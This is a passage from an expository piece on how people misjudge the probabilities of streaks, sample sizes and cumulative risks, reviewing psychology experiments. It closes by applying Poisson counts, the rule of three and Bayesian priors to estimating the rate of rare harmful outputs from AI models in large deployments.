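Hahn and Warren combined this with a limit on memory. They imagined an observer who can remember only the last few outcomes, perhaps four, and so sees a series through a window that moves along one toss at a time. In more than half of all 20-toss series, HHHH never appears in that window. When a psychologist later asks whether HHHH or HHHT is more likely, the observer picks HHHT. This is wrong for exactly four tosses, where the two are equally likely, but it fairly reflects what the observer has seen. Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in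 *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, describe this as applying a correct rule to the wrong question.

Experience could also encourage the gambler's fallacy more directly. Suppose someone draws beads from an urn with ten red and ten green ones, without putting any back. After four reds in a row, the chance of drawing green next is 10 in 16, so it is correct to expect a change. Much of everyday life may be more like the urn than like a coin. Farmer and colleagues show that someone who sees only short stretches of draws could hardly tell the two apart, because four reds in a row fail to appear about equally often whether or not the beads are put back.

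People can still be wrong about long series. The chance of six heads in a row is only 12% in 20 tosses but 80% in 200, so someone watching short series is right to find such a streak unusual. A person who expected the same of a long series would make the mistake that the encyclopedia article attributes to roulette players, even with accurate memories of the short ones.

### Two tests of the experience account

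If seeing outcomes in short stretches makes streaks look strange, seeing longer stretches should make them look more normal. Farmer and colleagues tested this by showing three groups the same 200 random outcomes in the same order, split into chunks of 100, 10 or 5. Before and after seeing them, participants made up random sequences and judged how random other sequences looked.

The breaks matter because the moving window can't span them. If all 200 outcomes were heads, an observer with a window of four would see HHHH 194 times in two chunks of 100, 140 times in twenty chunks of 10, and 80 times in forty chunks of 5. Longer chunks also remove most of the difference between HHHH and HHHT. A chunk of 10 tosses contains HHHH 24.5% of the time and HHHT 41.4% of the time, but in a chunk of 100 both are nearly certain, at 97.3% and 99.97%.

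The results strongly supported Hahn and Warren's prediction that people who see longer chunks will accept and produce more streaks. If people simply applied a fixed idea of what randomness looks like, the position of the breaks should have made no difference, so this is good evidence that experience shapes people's sense of what looks random. However, the participants were inventing sequences and judging their appearance, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have estimated the probability of a streak.

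In the first of three experiments, Reimers and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely each of the 112 possible strings of four, five or six outcomes was to occur in a sequence of coin flips. The strings' true chances of appearing at least once differ for the reasons Hahn and Warren described. If people have learned those chances from experience, their ratings should follow them.

This can separate the two accounts because resemblance and probability often differ. For example, HHHT and HHTT are equally likely to appear in 20 tosses, but only HHTT is half heads. Critics had long complained that "representativeness" was too vague to test, since psychologists had used it to explain both the gambler's fallacy and the opposite belief that a streak will continue. Reimers and colleagues therefore broke it down into measurable parts: how close a string is to half heads, how often it switches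 between heads and tails, and how hard it is to describe in a shorter form (HTHTHT is "HT three times").

These measures explained the ratings better than the true probabilities did. The other two experiments, which offered payment and asked participants to choose the more likely of two strings, had similar results. Reimers and colleagues concluded that people rely on several kinds of resemblance at once and are not sensitive to the real differences in how often strings occur.

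The two sets of results are compatible, because people could learn from short stretches roughly how mixed a random series looks without learning how often each particular pattern appears in it. But the experiments that most directly test Hahn and Warren's more specific claim, that people's judgements reflect the true chances of seeing each pattern, give it little support. For now, resemblance is the better explanation of why HHHH seems less likely than HHHT, though people's idea of a random series may come partly from experience.

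### Large samples, where people err the other way

It's tempting to sum all this up by saying that people underestimate extreme outcomes. In large samples, though, they often do the opposite.

Kahneman and Tversky asked people which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, it would have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25. Most respondents did not choose the smaller hospital. When other people were asked to sketch the distribution of sample averages, they drew nearly the same curve for small and large samples, and the curves were too wide for both.

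Kahneman and Tversky explained this by representativeness too. A day when 60% of the babies born are boys resembles the population equally at either hospital, so anyone who judges by resemblance will think such days are equally likely at both. But people could also ignore sample size for some other reason, and *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* treats the two errors as conceptually distinct.

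People don't always ignore sample size, either. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, reviewed 35 studies in which people chose between a larger sample, a smaller sample and "no difference". In the 29 that asked about many repeated samples, as the hospital question does, the median share of correct answers was 33%, which is what guessing would produce. In the six that asked about a single sample from each source, such as one day at each hospital, the median was 76%. Most people seem to know that a large sample is more trustworthy than a small one, but can't use this to judge how averages vary over a year. Sedlmeier found that people asked to draw the spread of average heights in samples of 20 or 200 drew the same curve as people asked to draw the spread of individual heights. They may have been answering an easier question correctly. Bar-Hillel (1979), in *The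 role of sample size in sample evaluation*, adds that when people do respond to size, they often seem to care about the share of the population sampled, which usually matters much less than the number of people in the sample.

The more often someone tosses a coin, the more likely a streak of six becomes, and the less likely it is that 60% of the tosses are heads. If people neglect the number of trials and give the same answer for a short series and a long one, they will underestimate streaks in the long series and overestimate lopsided totals. In the crudest case, which psychologists call the constant heuristic, a person gives the single-trial probability for any number of trials. Still, people do seem to associate rare events with long series. In three studies, *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, by Oppenheimer and Monin, found that people think an event that seems rare came from a longer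 sequence than one that seems common.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for the error about totals in their paid experiments. For sets of 1,000 flips, participants estimated how often the number of heads fell into each of five ranges, which the researchers had chosen to be about equally likely:

| Heads in 1,000 flips | True frequency | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–487 | 21.5% | 26% |
| 488–496 | 20% | 12.5% |
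| 497–503 | 18% | 21% |
| 504–512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513–1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

Participants gave too much probability to results at both ends of the range, as if the proportion in a large sample could easily be far from one half. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, who built a formal model of this mistake, call it "non-belief in the law of large numbers". But participants also overestimated the middle range, by more than the gambler's fallacy could account for. They gave too little probability to results between the middle and the ends.

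The question used equal ranges because the way possible answers are divided up can change people's estimates. The Pittsburgh participants put the chance of exactly five heads in ten flips at 20% on average when it was one of 11 possible totals, and at 39% when the only options were "five heads" and "anything else". The true figure is 24.6%. People's estimates drift toward equal shares for every category. Most earlier studies had used categories in which extreme results were much rarer than middling ones, so this drift would have inflated estimates of the extremes even if people had no mistaken beliefs about them. In the five-range question, equal shares would be 20% each, so the drift can't explain why people gave 26% and 27% to the ends.

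For sets of ten flips, the error disappeared once Benjamin and colleagues allowed for the effect of the categories. People's estimates of how often each number of heads occurs were about right, including for ten heads out of ten. But the same people had said, on average, that after nine heads another head is only about half as likely as a tail. If that were true, nine heads followed by a tail would be twice as common as ten heads. The tail could also come in any of nine other positions, and nobody would expect those orders to be rarer, so nine heads out of ten would be at least 20 times as common as ten. The true ratio is 10 to 1, and participants' direct estimates of the totals were close to it.

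So people can underestimate the chance that a streak will continue and still be roughly right about how often the whole streak occurs, at least when it fills a short series. We can't use what someone expects on the next spin to work out how badly they would misjudge the chance of six straight losses somewhere in 200 spins, so an experimenter would have to ask them about the 200 spins.

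## Why people underestimate the chance of at least one failure

Psychologists have often asked people about a whole series of trials, but usually about the chance of at least one bad outcome, not a streak. Suppose a medicine has a 7% chance of causing a mild headache each time someone takes it. If someone takes it once a day for 30 days, how likely are they to get at least one headache? If the days are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.93^30, or 88.7%. A researcher at Niigata University in Japan put this question to people online for *Probability of minority inclusion is underestimated* (2024), and their median answer was 11%.

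When people estimate the chance of at least one failure, many give one of a few particular wrong answers, and each comes from a recognisable shortcut. Hardly anyone can work out 0.93^30 in their head, but if people were only guessing, their answers should be scattered on both sides of the truth.

### Shortcuts and the answers they give

| Shortcut | Working | Answer (truth: 88.7%) |
|---|---|---|
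| Constant heuristic | 7%, however many days | 7% |
| Anchoring with too little adjustment | Start at 7% and move up | Perhaps 20% |
| Expected number read as a percentage | 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 | About 2% |
| One divided by the number of trials | 1/30 | About 3% |
| Multiplication | 7% × 30 = 210% | 210%, or 100% if capped |

People who use the constant heuristic may not notice that the 7% applies to a single day, or they may confuse the share of days with a headache with the chance of at least one headache in a month.

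Tversky and Kahneman proposed a different explanation in their 1974 article on judgment under uncertainty. People often estimate a number by starting from one they already have (the anchor) and adjusting it too little. Here the anchor is 7%, and someone who guesses 20% has adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

Anchoring can also explain the opposite error. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, but overestimate the chance that all of them will. Someone estimating the chance of 30 days without a headache starts from the 93% chance for a single day. The correct answer is 11.3%, so if they only adjust down to 60%, their estimate is far too high.

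Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) point out in *Is there something special with probabilities?* that averaging would produce the same pattern. When every trial carries the same 7% risk, the average risk is also 7%, so averaging and the constant heuristic give identical answers. Their answers differ only when the risks vary between trials. If the four steps of a production line have error risks of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the average is 2%, but the chance of at least one error is 7.8%.

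The expected number of headaches, 2.1, is useful, but people who report it as a probability of 2% have misread it. Samuel Pepys had a related difficulty in the seventeenth century. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, recall that he wrote to Isaac Newton to ask whether three events were equally likely: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, and at least three with 18. Each event means rolling at least the expected number of sixes, but the probabilities are 66.5%, 61.9% and 59.7%.

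Multiplying the risk by the number of trials is the only shortcut in the table that gives too high an answer. It works well while the result is small and goes badly wrong later:

| Days | 7% × days | True chance of at least one headache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 35% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 70% | 51.6% |
| 14 | 98% | 63.8% |
| 30 | 210% | 88.7% |

The product is the expected number of headaches, written as a percentage. People who cap it at 100% overestimate the true chance by at most about 37 percentage points, because the true chance is already at least 63% when the product reaches 100%. The constant heuristic, by contrast, can be wrong by almost 100 points when the risk is small and the series is long enough.

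### The Niigata experiments

Most of the Niigata questions are about groups of people. For example, a teacher with 30 new students might wonder whether any of them is colour-blind. The calculation is the same as for the headaches, with people instead of days.

In Experiment 1, each of 429 online workers answered five such questions. Everyone answered one about a blood type that 20% of the population has. The chance that at least one person in a group of 30 has it is 99.9%, but the median answer was 20%. About 18% of participants answered 20, and another 16% answered 6, the expected number of people in the group with that blood type.

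Participants who said they had understood the question gave a median answer of 40%. The median was 30% among those with roughly four or more years of higher education and 20% among the rest, but 90.6% of the more educated group still answered too low. That last figure slightly exaggerates how badly people did, because they had to answer in whole numbers and even 99% counted as too low. A question about a trait that 3% of people have is a fairer test, because the true chance that at least one person in a group of 30 has it is 59.9%, so people can easily err in either direction. On that question, 85% answered too low.

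The kind of trait made little difference to the answers. Some participants answered about colour-blind people and gay or bisexual students, others about people with perfect pitch, and others about an invented gene. If prejudice or wishful thinking had caused the error, the answers should have differed more. People also didn't seem to think the traits were rarer than the questions stated. When they estimated how common such traits were, their figures were about right or too high.

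Experiment 2 tested whether the arithmetic was the obstacle. Only four of 48 students used the correct method on any of the questions. The researcher then asked them to describe, without calculating, how they would solve such a problem, and 12.5% gave the right method. Once they had the formula and a computer, 60% got the right answer, and another 15% gave the chance that nobody has the trait. Most of the students could do the calculation when given the formula, but few could work out the method themselves.

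In Experiment 3, 526 online workers answered one of six versions of the 7% problem:

| Version | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one gay or bisexual student among 30 | 7% | 88.7% |
| The same, after an easier warm-up question | 7% | 88.7% |
| How many of 100 classes of 30 include at least one | 10 classes | 88.7 classes |
| At least one at a job fair of unstated size | 9.5% | Depends on the size |
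| No gay or bisexual student among 30 | 40% | 11.3% |
| At least one headache in 30 days | 11% | 88.7% |

As a warm-up meant to serve as a hint, participants estimated the chance that at least one of 30 train passengers was a man (or, for some participants, a woman). This is practically certain, even though each sex is only half the population. The hint did not help them with the next question.

When the question asked about 100 classes, 77% of answers were too low, compared with 85% in the original version. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Fewer people gave answers below 7, but more answered exactly 7.

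Leaving out the group size made no clear difference to participants' answers. They later reported imagining a median of 100 students at the job fair. In a group of that size, the chance of at least one gay or bisexual student is 99.9%. People who had imagined a bigger crowd did not give clearly higher answers, which suggests that they didn't know how to use the group size.

The probabilities that the group has no such student and that it has at least one must add up to 100%, but the median answers were 40% and 7%, which add up to only 47%. The median for "no student" was 29 points too high, and the median for "at least one" was 82 points too low. The 40% median could come from a mixture of very high and very low answers, so we shouldn't conclude that people understand the "no student" question. Still, the wording of the question clearly affects the size of the error.

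People also gave higher answers about the medicine than about the group, though the probabilities were identical. They tended to use different shortcuts. Many stayed at 7% for the medicine, while the most common answer for the group was 3%, apparently from dividing one by 30. Nobody seems to have divided in the earlier experiments, where the same page asked about groups of 30 and 80. Dividing would have given the larger group the lower chance, which people could see was wrong. A question about AI failures can likewise be about whether any user will see one, or whether one user will see one during a month. The group wording may draw lower answers, but the medians of 7% and 11% differ very little compared with how far both are from 88.7%.

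These were quick online questions about imaginary groups, and participants had little reason to try hard. They also reported low confidence, averaging about 2 or lower on a scale from 1 to 4 in every version. But students in real classrooms did no better when they estimated the chance that at least one person in the room had a gene found in 7% of the population. Their median answer was 3.9% in a room of 17, where the true chance was 70.9%, and 7% in a room of 51, where it was 97.5%.

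### When people overestimate

Other experiments have found estimates that are too high. In 1997 the psychologist J. K. Doyle published four studies in which people estimated how risks build up over time. In one scenario, a house had a 0.5% chance each year of being hit by a natural disaster, and participants estimated the chance of at least one hit over periods from a month to 50 years. According to McCloy and colleagues, the most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, and nobody used the correct method. Some participants gave probabilities above 100%, while others dropped the method at that point.

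Multiplying a yearly risk of 0.5% by 50 years gives a 25% chance of at least one failure, which is close to the true figure of 22.2%. With a yearly risk of 5% over 25 years, the same method gives 125%, when the true figure is 72%.

Not all of Doyle's participants erred in this direction. Some did not see that the chance of at least one event rises with time (16% for disasters and 28% for contraceptive failures). In an earlier study of contraception by Shaklee and Fischhoff, only half of the participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy keeps falling over the years.

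It isn't clear why multiplication was common among Doyle's participants but rare in the Niigata group questions. Doyle's participants answered for a whole list of periods, which may have drawn their attention to how a risk grows. Another suggestion is that people abandon multiplication when the product exceeds 100%, as 7% × 30 does, but that wouldn't explain why participants also rarely multiplied 3% by 30, which gives only 90%.

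In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues found both errors in a single survey about floods. The answers fell into two clusters, one far too low and the other moderately too high. We would expect roughly this pattern if some people give the yearly risk unchanged and others multiply it by the number of years. Multiplying, with answers capped at 100%, overshoots by at most 37 percentage points. The average of such answers could be close to the truth even if almost nobody gave a good estimate.

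The survey also included choices about insurance. Half of the participants made them before estimating the risk, and half afterwards. People who underestimated the risk of flooding over many years made riskier choices. That doesn't prove that the low estimates caused the choices, because people who dislike paying for insurance may also tend to think floods are unlikely.

### Risks that people learn from experience

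In all these experiments, people were told the risk of a single trial. In daily life, they often have to learn it from experience. When they do, they tend to act as if a rare event were rarer than it is, even if they overestimate its probability when asked.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, showed that the same person can overestimate the chance of a rare event and still give it too little weight when choosing. In their first study, 24 students in Israel chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points in 15 of the 100 rounds and nothing in the rest, so the total loss over the whole game was the same for both. Nobody told the students the odds, but after each round they saw the result of both buttons. In the second half of the game, they also estimated the chance that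 the 20-point loss would come up next.

On average, the students put the chance of the loss at 27%, though it had come up in about 16% of the rounds so far. Someone who believed the 27% should have expected to lose an average of 5.4 points a round by pressing the risky button, and so avoided it. Yet the students chose it 80% of the time in those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if it were rarer than it was.

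An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev makes it less likely that the students just preferred taking a chance to accepting a certain loss. Participants repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 9 points and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 10, so the average loss was the same. They took the gamble only 37% of the time, and again seemed to give too little weight to the rare event, which here was the 10% chance of losing nothing.

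The usual explanation is that people rely on a small sample of what they have seen. Suppose a student recalls two earlier rounds at random. If each round has a 15% chance of a loss, there is a 72% chance that neither contains one, and the risky button then looks safe. Students chose the risky button 74% of the time over the whole game, which happens to be close to that figure. But people don't recall rounds at random, and recent rounds seem to count for more. Right after a 20-point loss, the students chose the risky button 56% of the time, compared with 77% after other rounds. Even larger samples can mislead when events are rarer. An event with a 1% chance per round will be missing from a sample of 20 rounds 82% of the time.

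Small samples can explain the students' choices but not their high estimates. Most small samples contain too few losses, but the rest contain enough extra ones to make up for it, so estimates based on them should average about 15%, not 27%. One explanation for the high estimates is random error, since a true probability close to zero leaves much more room to guess too high than too low. Another is the gambler's fallacy. The students' estimates averaged 18% after a loss and 28% after other rounds, as though they thought a loss was due whenever the last round hadn't had one. Most rounds had no loss, so this belief raised their estimates most of the time. It can't be the whole explanation, because even 18% was too high.

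The high estimates and the risky choices therefore seem to have separate causes. Barron and Yechiam found a similar mismatch between beliefs and behavior outside the laboratory. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people believed that the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

Overestimating the risk of a single trial doesn't make up for underestimating the risk over a long series, because the second error is much larger. Suppose someone thinks a 7% daily risk is 12%, and also gives 12% as the chance of at least one failure in 30 days. If the days are independent, the correct answer is about 89%, so the estimate is still 77 points too low.

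### Helping people get it right

The most successful remedy is to guide people through the problem one trial at a time. Imagine 1,000 people take the headache medicine. On the first day, 70 get a headache and 930 don't. On the second day, 7% of those 930 get their first headache, which leaves 865 who have had none. After the third day, 804 are left. After 30 days, about 113 are left, so 887 have had at least one headache. The important step is to apply each day's risk only to the people who have not yet had a headache.

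McCloy and colleagues tested this with 37 people, most of them students in Dublin, on three problems that each covered three trials. One problem was about an eye infection that strikes 30% of a village every year. All participants worked through the years in order, but about half answered questions about the people who had stayed healthy so far, while the others answered questions about all 1,000 villagers each year. The first group averaged 22.0 correct answers out of 24, and the second averaged 15.4. On the final question of each problem, which asked how many were harmed at least once, the first group averaged 2.1 correct out of 3 and the second averaged 1.1.

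Participants showed their working, so the researchers could see where they went wrong. Some used the constant heuristic and thought that 700 villagers would remain uninfected however many years passed. Others subtracted another 300 each year and got 700, 400 and 100. That implies 900 infections after three years, the same as multiplying 30% by three, when the correct number is 657.

The second experiment, with 58 students, asked about people harmed rather than people spared, using a fruit that makes 20% of people ill with each portion. Students whose questions focused on those not yet ill averaged 6.1 correct answers out of 8, compared with 4.3 for the others. Neither experiment tested whether people could later solve such a problem without the guiding questions. The problems, with three trials and round numbers, were also much easier than one with 30 trials at 7%.

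In the first Dublin experiment, using frequencies ("30 out of every 100 people") instead of percentages made no reliable difference, although many psychologists had expected frequencies to be easier to reason about. This result fits the small effect of asking about 100 classes in Japan.

Practice with feedback helps too. Juslin and colleagues gave 40 students a series of problems. Half the students judged problems with four separate risks, and the other half judged problems with four viruses that together determined the level of a substance in the blood. At first most students answered as if they were averaging. After 60 problems with the correct answer shown each time, their typical error fell from 23 points to 9. But the students estimating the chance of at least one error had mostly learned to add up the risks instead of discovering the right formula. Some reported only part of the total,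 such as 80% of it, to avoid overshooting. This works for the problems they practised on, but could fail badly with 30 trials.

It is simpler to give people the answer. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, did this in six online experiments in which participants could pay a small, certain cost to avoid a 1% chance of a large loss in each round. Some saw the 1% figure. Others saw that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. One participant in every hundred or so, chosen at random, received real money based on their choices. These are the estimated shares who chose protection in the first round:

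| Study | Participants | Saw 1% per round or year | Saw 26% over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58.4% | 70.1% |
| 2: flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| 3: flood insurance, losses carried forward | 1,051 | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| 4: flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72.0% | 77.7% |

The effect generally lasted through all 15 rounds, even though participants saw after each round whether a loss had occurred. The exception was in Study 4, where the effect disappeared in the round immediately after a flood. In Study 3, a higher insurance price reduced purchases but did not weaken the effect. Participants in Study 4 who saw both the yearly and the 30-year figures bought insurance at a rate between the rates for those who saw only one or the other.

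The last two experiments varied the length of the period. In Study 5, 1,081 people saw the risk over 1, 5, 10, 30 or 200 years. Those who saw the five-year figure, about 5%, were 14 points more likely to buy insurance than those who saw the one-year figure. The 200-year figure of 87% raised purchases by 17 points, not reliably more than the five-year figure did. In Study 6, 2,303 people saw one of five probabilities, from 1% to 87%, over either 10 or 200 years. Higher probabilities led more people to buy insurance, but the effect was half as strong over 200 years as over 10. Apparently people responded somewhat to the length of the period as well as to the size of the number.

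These experiments measured whether people bought insurance, not how well they understood the risk. In most of them the insurance cost the same as the average loss, so neither buying nor declining was a mistake. A rise in purchases therefore doesn't by itself show that people decided better. Chaudhry and colleagues do show that people can respond differently to a correct statement of a small risk depending on the period the statement covers.

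The final Niigata experiment, with 289 people, suggests that people will accept the correct probability when they are told it. Some of them read that if 3% of the population is colour-blind, a group of 80 has a 91% chance of including at least one colour-blind person. On average they rated this between "neither believable nor unbelievable" and "a little believable", and afterwards they agreed slightly more with statements about making public signs and classrooms easier for colour-blind people. Another group estimated how many of the 80 would be colour-blind. The expected number is 2.4, and 92% of this group answered 2 or 3. People who would struggle to work out the probability of at least one can often work out the expected number without help.

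### How much representativeness explains

If people ignore the number of trials, as many ignored the number of births in the hospital problem, the representativeness heuristic could lead them to give the same answer however many trials there are. But they can also get the same 7% without judging resemblance, by averaging the risks or mistaking a share of the population for a probability.

Belief in the law of small numbers actually predicts the opposite error in the Niigata problems. Someone who holds it should expect every group of 30 to contain about two people with a 7% trait, and so should be almost certain that there is at least one. A few participants did reason like this. They worked out the expected number, saw that it was above one, and answered 90% or 100%, which is much closer to the truth than 7%. The same belief would produce an underestimate in a group of five, where the expected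 number is only 0.35 and a typical group has nobody with the trait. (The true chance of at least one is 30%.)

The other shortcuts have little to do with resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman treated anchoring as a separate heuristic, and people who multiply the risks or report an expected number as a percentage are making errors of calculation or interpretation. Juslin and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overused representativeness as an explanation, even for some of its most famous examples. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It seems to be just as common in problems where resemblance offers no guidance, and averaging the two probabilities would produce it. Representativeness is a better explanation for the students who thought a 20-point loss was less likely just after one had occurred, since that is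 the gambler's fallacy.

Representativeness and anchoring predict opposite errors about the chance of six losses in six roulette spins, which is 1.8%. People who expect every short series to look balanced should put it too low, while people who start from the 51% chance of losing one spin and adjust too little should put it too high. Participants in Bar-Hillel's and several other early gambling experiments overestimated the chance of such unbroken series. They could still underestimate the chance of a streak in a longer session. A player who put the chance of six straight losses in six spins at 10%, more than five times the true figure, and gave the same answer for 200 spins would be far too low, because the true chance is then about 84%.

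## What a clean test says about a large deployment

In most of the experiments on repeated risks, people knew the risk of a single trial. AI developers usually have to estimate it from tests, and a rare failure may not turn up in the tests.

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer in 1 out of every 100,000 uses on average. The developer tests it 1,000 times and releases it, and people then use it a million times. Assume for simplicity that uses are independent and that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users send. The chance that none of the 1,000 tests produces the harmful answer is 0.99999^1,000, or 99.0%. The million uses would produce 10 failures on average, and the chance of two or more is 99.95%.

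### How many failures to expect

Ten is only the average. The Poisson distribution, which gave the chance of no losing streak in a long session, also gives the chance of any other number of events. If λ is the expected number of failures, the chance of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. The formula comes from counting. When k is small compared with n, there are about n^k/k! ways to choose which k of the n uses fail. Each choice has a probability of p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and for a small p the last factor is very close to e^(−np). Multiplying these together and writing λ for np gives the formula. For a million uses with λ = 10, the probabilities are:

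| Failures in a million uses | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 0.045% |
| 2–4 | 2.9% |
| 5–9 | 42.9% |
| 10–14 | 45.9% |
| 15–19 | 8.0% |
| 20 or more | 0.35% |

The count falls between 4 and 17 about 97.5% of the time. If one batch of a million uses produces 14 failures, the model hasn't necessarily got worse, because a count of 14 or more happens by chance in about one batch in seven.

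For the 1,000 tests, λ is 0.01, so the developer has a 1% chance of seeing one failure and about a 1-in-20,000 chance of seeing two or more.

### The gaps between failures

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, failures are 100,000 uses apart on average, but the gaps vary widely. A gap is longer than x uses if the next x uses all go well, which has a probability of about e^(−x/100,000). About 10% of gaps are shorter than 10,000 uses, half are shorter than 69,000, and 5% are longer than 300,000.

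The next failure is more likely to come on the very next use than on any other single use. For it to come on exactly the 50,000th use from now, the 49,999 uses before it must all go well, so each later position is slightly less likely than the one before. This is why independent failures often arrive close together. If ten failures occur in the million uses, there is a 61% chance that at least two are within 10,000 uses of each other, and an 87% chance of a stretch of at least 200,000 uses with no failure.

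Suppose people use the model 10,000 times a day for 100 days. On average it fails once every ten days, but the chance that at least one day has two or more failures is 37%. Someone who believes in the law of small numbers would expect the failures to be more evenly spread, and might look for a common cause when two arrive on the same day. Sometimes there is one, such as a faulty update, but two failures in a day are weak evidence of one.

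### The rule of three

Normally the developer doesn't know the failure rate and has only the 1,000 clean tests to go on. That result is compatible with very different rates:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests are all clean | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 100 |
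| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

Clean tests are strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100. They hardly help to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, because the tests would usually be clean either way.

Statisticians conventionally draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. For m tests, this is the value of p for which (1 − p)^m = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

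p ≈ 3/m

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests is about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate in the example is 300 times lower, but the developer can't learn that from the tests.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If developers calculated such bounds for many models, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the model's true rate. To say that this particular model has a 95% chance of a rate below 0.3%, the developer would also need to know how plausible each rate was before the tests. When tests do show failures, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two.

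Some statistical software gives a slightly higher bound. As GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A rate can't be below zero, so when there are no failures the interval gives 97.5% confidence. For 1,000 clean tests, its upper end is 0.37%.

The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to that article's main example, a contrast agent used in radiology. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve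 times that of the standard agent. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of no serious reactions among 167 patients.

A decade later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Endoscopic surgery was booming, and surgeons were claiming series of operations without a single death or complication.

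To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean tests. A model that fails at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in the million planned uses is below one, the developer would need three million clean tests. To be equally confident that the chance of at least one failure in those uses is below 5%, the developer would need about 58 million.

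*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule is awkward for comparing a clean result with one that includes failures, and that combining several bounds gives too pessimistic an estimate. Suppose the developer checks each of the 1,000 answers for ten kinds of harm and finds none. Adding the ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3%, but since no answer contained any of the ten harms, applying the rule once to all of them together gives a bound of 0.3%.

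### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the tests. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After m clean tests, the chance of no failure in the next n uses is then

(m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

A short proof of the formula draws the failure rate at random between 0 and 1, then draws another random number for each trial and counts the trial as a failure if its number is below the rate. The m tests are all clean exactly when the rate is the smallest of the m + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(m + 1). The tests and the n later uses all pass without failure exactly when the rate is the smallest of m + n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the later uses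 are all free of failures after clean tests.

When the number of future uses equals the number of clean tests, the chance of no failures is almost exactly one half. A developer whose system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure has about an even chance of seeing none in the next 1,000 uses, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing none in a million.

### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior is a strange description of what anyone believes about a rare failure, though it may seem neutral. It gives a 99% chance that the failure rate is above 1%, and only a 1-in-100,000 chance that it is 1 in 100,000 or lower. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of a rate that low rises only to 1%.

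Statisticians have other priors for cases where they know little. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%. A developer who does have relevant experience can use an informative prior instead. Suppose the developer's knowledge of earlier models is worth about as much as having watched 100,000 uses of this one and seen one failure. After 1,000 clean tests, the three priors give very different forecasts for a million uses:

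| Prior | Expected failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 1,000 | About 3,000 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | About 500 | About 1,900 | 97% |
| Informative | 9.9 | About 30 | 91% |

With the informative prior, the expected number of failures was 10 before the tests, and 1,000 clean results lowered it by only 1%, to 9.9. This forecast is based almost entirely on earlier models, so its accuracy depends on how closely the new model resembles them.

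Winkler and colleagues argue that priors meant to carry no information can't make the analysis objective, because different ones lead to conflicting results when the data contain no events. They recommend basing the prior on what is known. For the contrast agent, they assumed an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound was 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

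Both assumptions sound reasonable, but the curve the researchers fitted to them also implies, though they don't mention it, that before any patient received the new agent there was about a two-in-three chance its risk was below one in a million. Few doctors would say that about a new drug when the old one harmed 15 patients in 10,000. A prior can match two plausible judgements and still be far off in the part that matters most for rare events.

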